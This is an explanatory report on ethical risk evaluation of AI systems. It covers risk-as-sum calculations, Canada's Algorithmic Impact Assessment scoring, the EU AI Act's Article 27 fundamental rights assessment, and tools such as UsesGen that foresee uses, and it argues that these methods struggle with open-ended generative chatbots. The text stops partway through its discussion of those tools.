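# Ethical risk evaluation as a way of regulating AI, and what it misses about generative models

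## What an ethical risk evaluation is, and why open-ended output makes it hard

In an ethical risk evaluation, an organisation judges whom a system could harm, how badly and how probably, and assesses those harms against stated values or rights before putting the system to use. An impact assessment is that judgement written up in a set form, often because a law requires it. Governments, standards bodies and companies have adopted the method for artificial intelligence (AI) because it comes early, while the people in charge can still change a design or drop it. The method suits a system with one job. It is much harder to list what could go wrong with generative models, because they produce text, images, sound or code in answer to open-ended requests.

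### The steps of an evaluation

Published procedures differ in length and vocabulary but have the same basic structure. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 181 documents, found 38 that gave practical guidance on assessing an AI system, and drew a generic procedure from them. The search for documents ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Most AI systems in use at that time sorted, scored or predicted.

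A bank that wants software to score loan applications would assess it roughly as follows. It makes someone responsible for the assessment, who describes what the software does, what data it takes in and what the bank hopes to gain. That person lists the people it could affect (applicants first, then their families, then neighbourhoods where credit might become scarce) and finds representatives for them. The team then lists possible harms, such as refusing a sound applicant, or refusing one ethnic group more often than another. It rates each harm for likelihood and severity and picks safeguards, perhaps a human review of every refusal. The bank then decides whether to go ahead. After launch, it monitors the software and repeats the assessment if the law or the technology changes or something unexpected happens.

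ISO/IEC's international standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), follows much the same process. It has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse (misuse that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour), and it includes a formal approval stage.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a tool written mainly for officials who buy AI systems, divides the severity of a harm into three parts. Scale is the gravity of the harm, rated on four levels from moderate or minor up to catastrophic. Scope is how many people the harm reaches and for how long. Remediability is how far the victims can get back to where they were before. Economic loss is rated low on remediability because people overcome it only with serious difficulty, and death is rated very low. The tool also rates likelihood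 on four levels. Some schemes turn such ratings into points, but UNESCO encourages teams to justify each one in words.

### Where the ethics comes in

A technical evaluation of the bank's software might measure only accuracy, or how often the score correctly predicts that a borrower will default. Data on defaults can't determine whether the software's errors are tolerable, so the bank needs a separate standard for that. Under a right to equal treatment, for instance, software that is 95% accurate overall could still fail because most of its errors affect one group. UNESCO takes its standard from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021 and which covers human rights, dignity, fairness and the natural environment. Teams apply part of this standard before they rate anything, by establishing that the system will not be used for social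 scoring or mass surveillance and that AI is a proportionate means to the aim.

Philosophers have set out what such a standard adds to a calculation of risk. In *Risk assessment*, Shrader-Frechette (1998) lists, among other things, the fair distribution of risks, free informed consent, due process and the rights of future generations. In *Risk*, Shrader-Frechette (1998) also asks who should define risk, who should evaluate it, and under what conditions anyone may impose it on a whole society. Technical assessments contain values too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry, critics have frequently found "hidden" ones that lead people to accept too much risk. In an ethical evaluation, the values are written down, so people can dispute them.

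The standard form of ethical risk evaluation comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, developers whose projects take federal money, cross state lines or meet certain other criteria must assess the environmental effects before they can get a permit, according to *A relationship and not a thing* (2022). Agencies also had to reply formally to every public comment, even one outside their remit. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) says this duty opened their decisions to outsiders. Assessments of social effects, human rights and privacy have their own long histories, and European data-protection law now requires an assessment wherever processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed impact assessments for algorithms. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist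 for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) says the proposal was inspired by the environmental statements that construction programmes have to produce.

That ancestry left behind the assumption that a project has a site. An assessor can find and consult the people who live along a road's route or in a dam's valley, but a chatbot has no site where an assessor could do this.

### Risk as a sum over uses

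Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two, but the usual way is to multiply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of this method in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American study of nuclear power from 1975, and describes the product as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines today.

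For a system with several uses, the same idea gives a sum:

R = Σ (nᵤ × pᵤ × sᵤ)

Here *u* runs over all the uses people make of the system, *n* is how often each use occurs in some period, *p* is the chance that one such use causes harm, and *s* is how severe that harm is. An evaluator can include only the uses on the list in this sum.

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot, and the evaluator lists three uses: drafting letters, looking up facts and writing code. Some staff also ask it which medicines they can take together. The figures below are invented. A severity of 1 is a wasted hour, and 200 is a lasting injury.

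| Use | On the list? | Conversations a month | Chance of harm | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Yes | 600,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Looking up facts | Yes | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 600 |
| Writing code | Yes | 95,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 380 |
| Combining medicines | No | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | | | 11,040 |

The list contains 99.5% of the conversations but only about 9% of the risk. Coverage, the share of real uses and harms that an evaluation's list contains, can therefore look high or low depending on whether one counts conversations or risk. More careful work on the listed uses would barely help, since halving the risk of all three would take only 520 off a total of 11,040. Even if the severity for the questions about medicines were 20 instead of 200, they would still make up almost half of the total risk.

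The sum helps identify which harms contribute most to the total, but it is a poor guide to what is acceptable. In this example, it treats fifty lasting injuries as equal to ten thousand wasted hours. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) objects to multiplication because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The paper instead defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, so that an analyst considers the whole list.

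Gaps in the list of scenarios matter more when the whole list is kept in view, and Kaplan and Garrick addressed that objection too. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that an analysis can cover only finitely many of the infinite possible scenarios, so the danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the method has this limitation, but replied that every alternative to building reactors needs a risk analysis with the same limitation, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one choice over another. They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from evidence, which always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list.

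Both replies are weaker for a chatbot than for a reactor. The list of risks leaves out far less for a tool that only scores loans than for an assistant that answers anything, so a company's options do not share the same gap, and the size of the gap can be a reason to prefer the narrower product. As for the "other" category, a clean record is evidence of safety only after a long period of use in which people would have noticed an accident. A new chatbot has no such record at launch, and the company may never learn of a harm that occurs in a private conversation.

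### When the user chooses the use

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. In loan scoring, the bank is the deployer, and it fixes the use by deciding that the software will score applications, what data it will use, and what consequence the score will have for the applicant. Someone at the bank might later reuse the scores to set insurance premiums, but that would also be a decision by an identifiable person, and the bank could require a new assessment first.

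With a chatbot, neither provider nor deployer has that control. A shop may install one to answer questions about deliveries, and a customer may type in a question about a divorce. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, an explanation of the Act by the German regulator, counts customer-service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks. That is reasonable as a judgement on customer service. It tells a shop little about the conversation on divorce, unless the shop has limited what the chatbot will answer. (The Act's own test of intended purpose turns on the use that the provider states.)

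Researchers who evaluate these models describe the same difficulty. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) write in *COMPL-AI Framework* that language models, unlike task-specific models such as image classifiers, may have uses that nobody can foresee. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) covers only application-specific systems and leaves general-purpose models to future work. It adds that several organisations often build different parts of one product, so it may be unclear whose evaluation should cover what. On UNESCO's form, teams pick the sector where they will apply a system, and the choices include education, health, construction and "General purpose". A team buying a chatbot could truthfully pick "General purpose", but it would then have to describe impacts specific to a context of use without having specified one.

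Evaluators can still test a generative model before launch by inventing plausible applications and trying the model in each. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends this, starting with high-risk applications, but warns that it cannot replace evaluating how people actually use the model. Had the company in the example started with high-risk applications, it would quite likely have thought of medicines. But there are always more plausible applications to test, and according to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), any selection is a value judgement that favours some issues over others. Evaluators therefore have to make ethical judgements earlier than in the bank's case, when they decide which uses to test.

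### Four ways to miss a harm

Unlisted uses, like the questions about medicines, are only one reason an evaluation can miss a harm. Evaluators can address them by learning more about what people do with the system, through wider consultation before launch and records of use afterwards.

Evaluators sometimes foresee how a technology will be used but miss the harm that use will cause. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and engineers reduced the number only by studying real accidents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. AI assessments can also miss harms because of what they measure. Metcalf and colleagues, quoted in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological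 Systems* (2023), point out that the "impacts" in an assessment are stand-ins for harms and often differ from them in kind. For example, a bank may record its rate of wrongful refusals as an impact, but that rate doesn't measure the harm a refusal does to a family that then turns to a moneylender.

Other harms appear only over time or across many people. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives the example of people who routinely rely on persuasive systems and may gradually lose their capacity for independent judgement. In the risk sum, *p* for one conversation is close to zero. Multiplying it by a large *n* gives the wrong answer because the formula treats each conversation as a separate event, while the effect of the hundredth depends on the ninety-nine before it. UNESCO does have teams consider cumulative effects, such as those on a population's digital literacy or existing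 prejudices, and tie them to particular groups where possible. But detecting these effects requires following the same users for months or comparing whole populations, which a team can't do before launch.

The last way an evaluation can fail is that someone lists the harm and nobody acts on it, which better forecasting can't fix. Stahl and colleagues found that most of the 38 procedures they studied appealed to the benefits of doing an assessment and contained little about legal duties or penalties for skipping it. Experience with environmental assessment suggests that this is a serious weakness. *A relationship and not a thing* argues that the central lesson of that experience is that how a regime makes people answer to one another matters more than what it requires the document to contain. For a long time, developers put harmful projects in already polluted places where disadvantaged communities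 lived, and agencies had to consider this injustice only after public anger and lawsuits led to an executive order. For each listed harm, someone needs a duty to respond, and someone else needs the standing to complain if that person doesn't.

Whether a harm counts as unforeseen or neglected depends on how specific the evaluator's list of risks is. An evaluator who lists "harmful content" could later claim to have foreseen almost any harm. A stricter test is whether an entry is specific enough for someone to choose a safeguard from it. "Users may come to harm" is too vague, but "Users may ask which medicines they can combine" passes, since a company could block such questions or refer the user to a pharmacist.

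### Knowing early, changing late

An evaluator who waits to see what people use a system for may find that it has become hard to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he writes in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This happens because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in its continuing, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes.

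The dilemma applies to software too, although a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can alter it overnight. Control is no longer technically easy once anyone can download a model and run it independently, because the provider can't recall the copies. Even a hosted chatbot soon becomes hard to change because people get used to it. Klenk cites evidence that generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, and mentions "update blues", the grief some users feel when a software update alters a companion they had grown used to. A provider that finds a harm in such a product also has to weigh the harm of removing it.

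Collingridge responded to the dilemma by looking for ways to keep decisions correctable. He proposed keeping several technical options available so that nobody depends on one, designing systems that lose little performance when someone makes a mistake, and slowing the entrenchment of a technology. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but leave out most of these remedies. For generative models, the remedies imply that an evaluation should list harms and also estimate how hard it would be to undo a release. A pilot with a thousand users and a review date is easier to correct than a launch to everyone, even if the evaluation lists the same harms for both.

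Klenk sees the dilemma as part of a wider problem of rapid change. A well-supported claim about what a generative model does may be out of date after the next version, so an assessment of the model can expire in a way that an assessment of a dam rarely does. He also describes a problem of scope. If scholars define the ethics of generative AI too broadly, it becomes the ethics of technology in general, and if they define it too narrowly, it breaks up into unconnected case studies of chatbots, creative tools or "griefbots". He adds a problem of demarcation, because without a clear boundary with neighbouring fields such as data ethics, old debates return under a new label. Evaluators face the problem of scope in practice. A list like "bias, privacy, safety" fits almost any software and doesn't identify a particular safeguard, while a list of individual uses never ends.

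Klenk tries to solve this problem by looking for a feature that many uses share. He proposes "experience-as-real", meaning that the outputs of generative models invite people to treat them as if they came from someone with intentions and understanding. Evaluators can then ask, without a complete list of uses, whether users will confide too much, trust too readily or grow attached. Asking about trust would have led them towards the conversations about medicines before anyone had thought of that use. The idea is less helpful for harms to people outside the conversation. A fake photograph of a classmate, for example, harms the classmate whether or not the user who generated it experienced the model as a person.

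## Assessing one known use: Canada's questionnaire and the EU rights assessment

Ethical risk evaluation works best when an organisation already knows which decision it wants to automate, as the bank with its loan software did. Canada's federal government and the European Union have both made an evaluation compulsory in such cases. Canadian departments answer a questionnaire, and their score determines which safeguards they need. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies and some companies will have to describe in words how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Both procedures give clear results for a model that scores benefit claims, but much less clear results for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits.

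### Who must complete Canada's questionnaire

In 2019 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for the rest of the federal government, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement covers systems that about 97 federal institutions developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which runs the tax system, because of the agency's founding law.

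The system must also play some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit or a benefit and appointing a civil servant. If the system only gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the applicant's file, the department still has to assess it, even though the officer makes the final decision. The type of technology makes no difference, and the guide's list of examples includes generative AI. But the software has to replace or assist human judgement, so a program that turns away everyone under 18 because the regulations set that age limit is exempt.

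A department completes the questionnaire twice. At the start of the design phase, many of its answers describe plans, such as whether it will consult the people the system affects most. Before launch, it answers again based on what it has done, and publishes this second version on the government's open-data portal. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

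### How answers become points

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording from the previous year's revision. The department describes the decision, rates its effects on a four-step scale from "reversible" to "irreversible", and estimates how long they could last. It then rates the possible impact on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and explains each choice. Other questions are about who collected the data, whether it represents the people the office serves, and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination.

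Suppose a federal benefits office wants a model that scores applications for housing benefit. The office and its points are invented, but the maximum scores are real.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | The office's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 91 |

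The office's risk score is 91 out of 169 points, or 53.8%. Its safeguards are scored separately, out of 77. Only a department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points may take 15% off its risk score. The office therefore needs 62 safeguard points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. If it gets them, its risk score falls to 91 × 0.85 = 77.35, or 45.8% of 169.

The percentage puts the system in one of four impact levels. The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

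| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | May be automatic | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | At least one expert | May be automatic | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A human | The department's most senior official |
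| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the Secretariat amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials. Some details may therefore have changed, but later sources confirm two of the main duties. The Government of Canada's guidance on expert review (2025) still requires at least one expert at Levels II and III, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule that a human makes the final decision at the top two levels.

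With 62 points for safeguards, the benefits office is at Level II and may let the model refuse people without an officer. With 61 points it gets no deduction, stays at 53.8% and is at Level III, where an officer has to make every final decision. The extra point might come from keeping a better log of changes to the software, which changes neither the model nor the harm to a family that it wrongly refuses. The deduction moves any system that scores between 51% and roughly 59% from Level III to Level II, and any system between 76% and 88% from Level IV to Level III.

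Good safeguards are a sensible reason for lighter rules, up to a point. But the safeguards that earn the deduction may have little to do with the one the office can then drop. For example, an audit trail helps someone work out afterwards how a wrongful refusal happened, whereas an officer might prevent it.

### What Article 27 requires

The EU procedure starts from a similar idea but uses no points. Under *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system, meaning one whose intended purpose falls in an area that the Act lists. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty also applies to banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to screen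 job applicants normally has no such duty, even though its system is high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this limited scope.

The deployer has to describe six things, which Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template* summarises. The benefits office, now in an EU country, could describe them for its scoring model like this:

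- **The process in which it will use the system:** the model scores each housing claim before an officer reads it.
- **The period and frequency of use:** every working day for two years, for about 4,000 claims a month.
- **The people and groups whom it could affect:** applicants and the people who live with them.
- **The specific risks of harm to them:** the model may give low scores to people with irregular earnings, who then lose money they need for rent.
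- **Human oversight:** an officer reads the full file before any refusal.
- **What happens if a risk becomes real:** applicants can appeal, and a named manager can switch the model off.

The office knows all of this before launch, or can learn it from old claims. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The duty applies to the first use of a system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the provider. It must update its own assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

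The EU postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the order of the six elements and comes with a notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

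Unofficial versions already exist, and some need very precise answers. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025) requires a deployer to state the system's specific purpose, its expected outputs and "an exact count" of how many times it will be used per day, week or month, a number that a benefits office can give for claims.

### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks of harm but gives no method for rating them. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has been developing one for several years. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and proposes elements for a template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a full procedure for researchers who apply for EU funding. The Commission's research department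 published this second work, a note, in May 2026. It isn't official EU guidance, although its method is meant to fit the AI Act.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how assessors rate the risk to each right separately, as low, medium, high or very high. They consider how likely the harm is and how many people it could reach, then how bad it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. They don't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. The note's annex gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which helps assessors think beyond the obvious rights.

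Mantelero wants a separate assessment partly because of experience with data-protection assessments. These are supposed to cover other rights too, but he argues that in practice assessors pay those rights limited attention and justify their decisions in the language of data protection. At the benefits office, such an assessor might study closely whether the model needs an applicant's bank statements and barely consider what happens to a family that can't pay the rent. Article 27 therefore has the rights assessment complement any data-protection assessment that already meets one of the duties (text on the website of DATUREX, a German consultancy).

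The Catalan Data Protection Authority has put the same approach into free software. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the program came out on 7 October 2026 and builds on a model that a working group under Mantelero developed and tried on four real cases. The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect and gives each right four ratings. After the user enters safeguards, the program recalculates the remaining risk. Mantelero's university said the four cases showed that assessors could work faster by avoiding long checklists. However, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data-protection and rights assessments, is 64 pages long.

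### What a total hides and what separate ratings leave open

Adding points lets a low score in one area make up for a high score in another. In the Canadian questionnaire, the impact questions are worth at most 52 points and the question about the type of decision at most 8. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points anywhere else, would get 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II, where the system may decide without a human. A system with harmless effects but the worst possible answers about its data would get 55 points, or 33%, and also be at Level II. Real systems are unlikely to be this lopsided, but even a system with the gravest effects reaches Level III only if it also gets about 27 points for things like its data, its algorithm or the public scrutiny around it.

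These weights are ethical judgements, although they look like arithmetic. Someone decided that questions about data could score slightly more points in total than questions about impact. The Secretariat publishes the maximum for each area, so critics can at least dispute that choice, which would be harder if they saw only a result such as "Level II".

Mantelero's method avoids this problem, but the office still has to weigh one right against another. Suppose the first version of the model wrongly refuses many people with irregular earnings, so the office rates the risk to the right to social assistance as high and the risk to data protection as low. A second version reads applicants' bank statements and makes fewer mistakes, so the risk to social assistance falls to medium and the risk to data protection rises to high. Separate ratings make this trade-off easy to see, which a total would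 not, but someone still has to choose which version to use and give reasons.

Article 27 also sets no rating at which a deployer must add a particular safeguard or give up the project. In Canada, by contrast, a score of 51% means that a human must make the final decision, whatever the department prefers. A regulator could combine the advantages of both approaches by attaching duties to the worst single rating, so that a "very high" for any right would require a human decision. Assessors would then have a reason to write "high" instead, but they have a similar reason to understate risks under a points system, and a reader can check one rating and its explanation more easily than the sum of 65 answers.

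### The same office launches a chatbot

Suppose the office adds a chatbot to its website that answers any question about benefits. A woman who has just left her partner asks whether she can claim housing benefit while her name is still on the old lease. The chatbot wrongly answers no, so she doesn't apply and loses the same money as someone whose claim the scoring model wrongly rejects.

The table applies the main questions from both procedures to the two systems.

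| What the office must state | Scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision it supports | Whether to grant housing benefit | Officially none, though people may use it to decide whether to apply |
| Its output | A score for each claim | Almost any text |
| How often the office will use it | About 4,000 claims a month | It can estimate conversations, but not how many will be about leases, debts or deportation |
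| Whom it could affect | Applicants and their households | Anyone who asks, and anyone they ask about |
| Whether the effects are reversible | Usually, through an appeal and back payment | Yes for wrong opening hours, perhaps not for a missed deadline |
| Whether the training data represent its clients | It can compare the data with past claims | It probably can't inspect the data |
| Who checks the output | An officer, before any refusal | Nobody, before the user reads it |
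| How people can complain | They appeal against the refusal letter | There is no letter, and they may never learn of the mistake |

The office can still give definite answers about who built the chatbot, how it protects what people type, and what it will do if the chatbot stops working. The answers that become vague are mostly about the consequences of using the chatbot, which are the reason for doing the assessment.

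Canada's scoring rules make this worse. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score. Suppose the chatbot would earn the same 91 points as the scoring model if the office knew everything about its use, but the office can't answer impact questions worth 20 of those points. The lowest options score zero, so the total falls to 71, or 42%, and the chatbot moves from Level III to Level II. This 20-point drop is larger than the deduction for good safeguards, which was about 14 points. The questionnaire does offer "unsure" for a few questions about data and consultation, with space for an explanation, but an explanation doesn't raise the level by itself. For a system with open-ended uses, a cautious rule would count an unknown impact as high until the department has evidence that it isn't.

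The wording also shows that the questionnaire's designers had older systems in mind. In the 2025 version, a department must state whether its model is "generative", but the examples are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, statistical methods that sort things into categories and can't hold a conversation. Departments can tick "content generation" as a capability, but its definition covers sorting and personalising content and doesn't mention open-ended answers.

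Mantelero's method works somewhat better. Nobody can list every question people will ask a chatbot, but the Charter contains a limited number of rights, and the office can go through them one by one. When considering social assistance, it would probably think of people who wrongly conclude that they can't claim. For non-discrimination, it might ask whether the chatbot makes more mistakes in minority languages. The office could identify important harms this way without a complete list of uses. It would still have trouble with the ratings, because the likelihood of harm to each right depends on what people ask. It could rate the chatbot separately for explaining rules, judging eligibility and drafting appeals, but that would again require a list of uses.

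### Whether the chatbot needs an assessment at all

The office may not have to do either assessment. The Government of Canada's guide exempts a chatbot that directs people to government websites, but not one that officers use to recommend a course of action. The benefits chatbot falls between these two examples. It gives people substantive advice, but the directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes, and the woman made her own decision not to apply. The chatbot is therefore probably exempt as long as only the public uses it, although the guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily in such cases.

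The chatbot's status under the directive could change without any change to the software. If officers start to consult it about difficult claims, or read its summaries of conversations with applicants, it supports their decisions and the directive applies. Under the guide, using an existing system for a different service counts as a modification that requires a new assessment. That rule works when a manager decides to extend the scoring model to disability benefits, but one officer could do much the same with a chatbot by opening another browser tab, and the department might not notice.

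In the EU, Article 27 covers deployers like the office because it is a public body. Its scoring model is high-risk because it evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits. A chatbot that the provider offers for general information probably isn't high-risk, so Article 27 wouldn't apply, even if many people type in their income and ask whether they qualify. Data-protection law may still require an assessment, because people will reveal a lot about themselves. Mantelero's criticism suggests that such an assessment could easily concentrate on privacy and overlook the benefit claims that people never make.

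The office could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the chatbot a narrower job. In the Canadian questionnaire, a department has to describe how it will confine the system to the needs it has identified. This question is routine for the scoring model, but it may be the most useful one for the chatbot. The office could restrict answers to approved pages about benefits and have the chatbot pass every question about a person's own eligibility to an officer. Most of the vague answers in the table would then become fairly definite. However, the chatbot would be less helpful, and the woman with the old lease would have to wait for a reply.

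### Who completes the assessments, and who takes part

Even for systems that clearly fall under the rules, the method works only if departments use it and answer honestly. Since April 2023, Canadian departments have had to publish the assessment before launching a system. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation, 2024) counted only 18 assessments published since 2019. That is a small number for about 97 institutions over five years, though it doesn't show how many systems departments should have assessed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries out the assessments.

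Departments assess themselves, which gives them an incentive to underestimate risk. A department's answers set the impact level, which determines whether any outside expert reviews the system. If a department underestimates the risk enough to reach Level I, no outside expert has to review the system and correct the mistake.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload show 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. These scores put the system at Level I on both the current scale and the scale in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, where the maximum was 126. The rating may well be right. Officers recalculate a claim if the client inquires about the file, which is a useful safeguard. But at Level I the department doesn't have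 to consult an expert or notify clients that it uses the system, and clients who don't know about the system have less reason to inquire.

Consulting the people a system affects adds little to a department's score. A department must state whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most and, if it didn't, explain why. All the consultation questions together are worth 10 of the 77 points for safeguards. A department could score nothing on them and still get the other 67 points, which is 87% of the maximum and above the 80% it needs for the deduction. The benefits office could therefore qualify to automate refusals without consulting anyone who claims housing benefit.

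Article 27 has a similar weakness. A deployer must identify the groups that a system could harm, but it doesn't have to consult them, and it sends its results to an authority rather than to those groups. CECU objects to the minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active public participation and more transparency, so that outsiders can check whether deployers comply. Some voluntary guidance offers more structure. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for public authorities, divides the assessment into five phases and bases it on international human rights standards.

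Participation also costs money, and it can produce findings that the organisation didn't want. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes an assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, in which the community took part. During the assessment, a front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot to the wider public. Young and Kneese ask who pays for such work, but they consider the most important question to be how an organisation responds to the evidence.

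## Experiments on how well people and software foresee uses and harms

Canada's questionnaire and the EU's rights assessment both depend on someone being able to describe what people will do with a system and what could go wrong. Developers often skip that step. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 32,000 model cards, the information sheets developers publish with their models. Developers had filled in the sections on intended uses and on risks in only 17–23% of the cards.

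Researchers have tried to help people foresee uses and harms by giving them software, usually a language model that suggests some, and have tested what people foresee with and without it. The lists were longer with the software, but it is much less clear whether they contain the harms that later occur.

### A list of uses for facial recognition

Herdel and colleagues built two tools on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. UsesGen generates uses of a technology, and RiskLabelling sorts them into the AI Act's risk classes. The researchers tested both on facial recognition and analysis software, which has a fixed function because it always identifies a face or reads something from it, such as tiredness.

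UsesGen prompts GPT-4 for uses in 46 areas of life. The researchers listed the areas because GPT-4 would otherwise have returned mainly the best-known uses. They took 40 from the AI Act and its amendments and six from a discussion in their group. Each use has five parts: the area, the purpose, the capability, who runs the system and who is subject to it. In one example, a school tracks attendance by matching students' faces with a database. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight of them as unlikely, including one that would track people's carbon footprints.

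For comparison, the lead author read 97 articles on facial recognition and extracted 75 different uses. UsesGen's list contained 72 of them, or 96%, though the matching was generous. "Detect fatigue in individuals", for instance, counted as a match for a system that detects tired drivers. The three missing uses were giving information about visitors to high-profile buildings, helping tourists meet people, and displaying a person's name and social-network activity on smart glasses. The list also had 16 uses that the researchers couldn't find in three million scientific papers, such as identifying illegal loggers.

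RiskLabelling classified 10 uses as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Herdel and colleagues then recruited 12 developers and 13 compliance experts, mostly through a website for paid study participants. Three compliance experts judged each use, and the majority agreed with RiskLabelling in 94.5% of cases.

This figure probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because the experts saw its label and reasoning before they gave their own answer. Herdel and colleagues suspect that some experts simply accepted the label. A better test would have experts classify the uses before they see the tool's answer. The experts' agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who objected to a label could disagree sharply with each other. RiskLabelling classed the identification of suspects in video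 footage as high-risk, but two experts wanted to prohibit it and a third wanted to lower it to limited or low risk.

Without seeing the labels, the developers rated how risky each use was for society on a seven-point scale. Herdel and colleagues report that the developers found most uses only slightly to moderately risky, although RiskLabelling had put 55% in the top two classes. "Most" may be too strong, because the reported share is about 20–25%, and even if that applies to "slightly" and "moderately" separately, the total is at most half. The scales also measure different things, since a use can be high-risk in law because of its area while a developer expects little harm from it. Still, the result suggests that a good list of uses doesn't by itself make developers see the risks. One developer said that for most colleagues risk was more of an afterthought.

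### When the function isn't fixed

A list of uses for facial recognition can be nearly complete. When prompted for uses in agriculture, GPT-4 suggested detecting plant diseases, which has nothing to do with faces. It had no plausible uses left to list because the technology is of little use to farmers.

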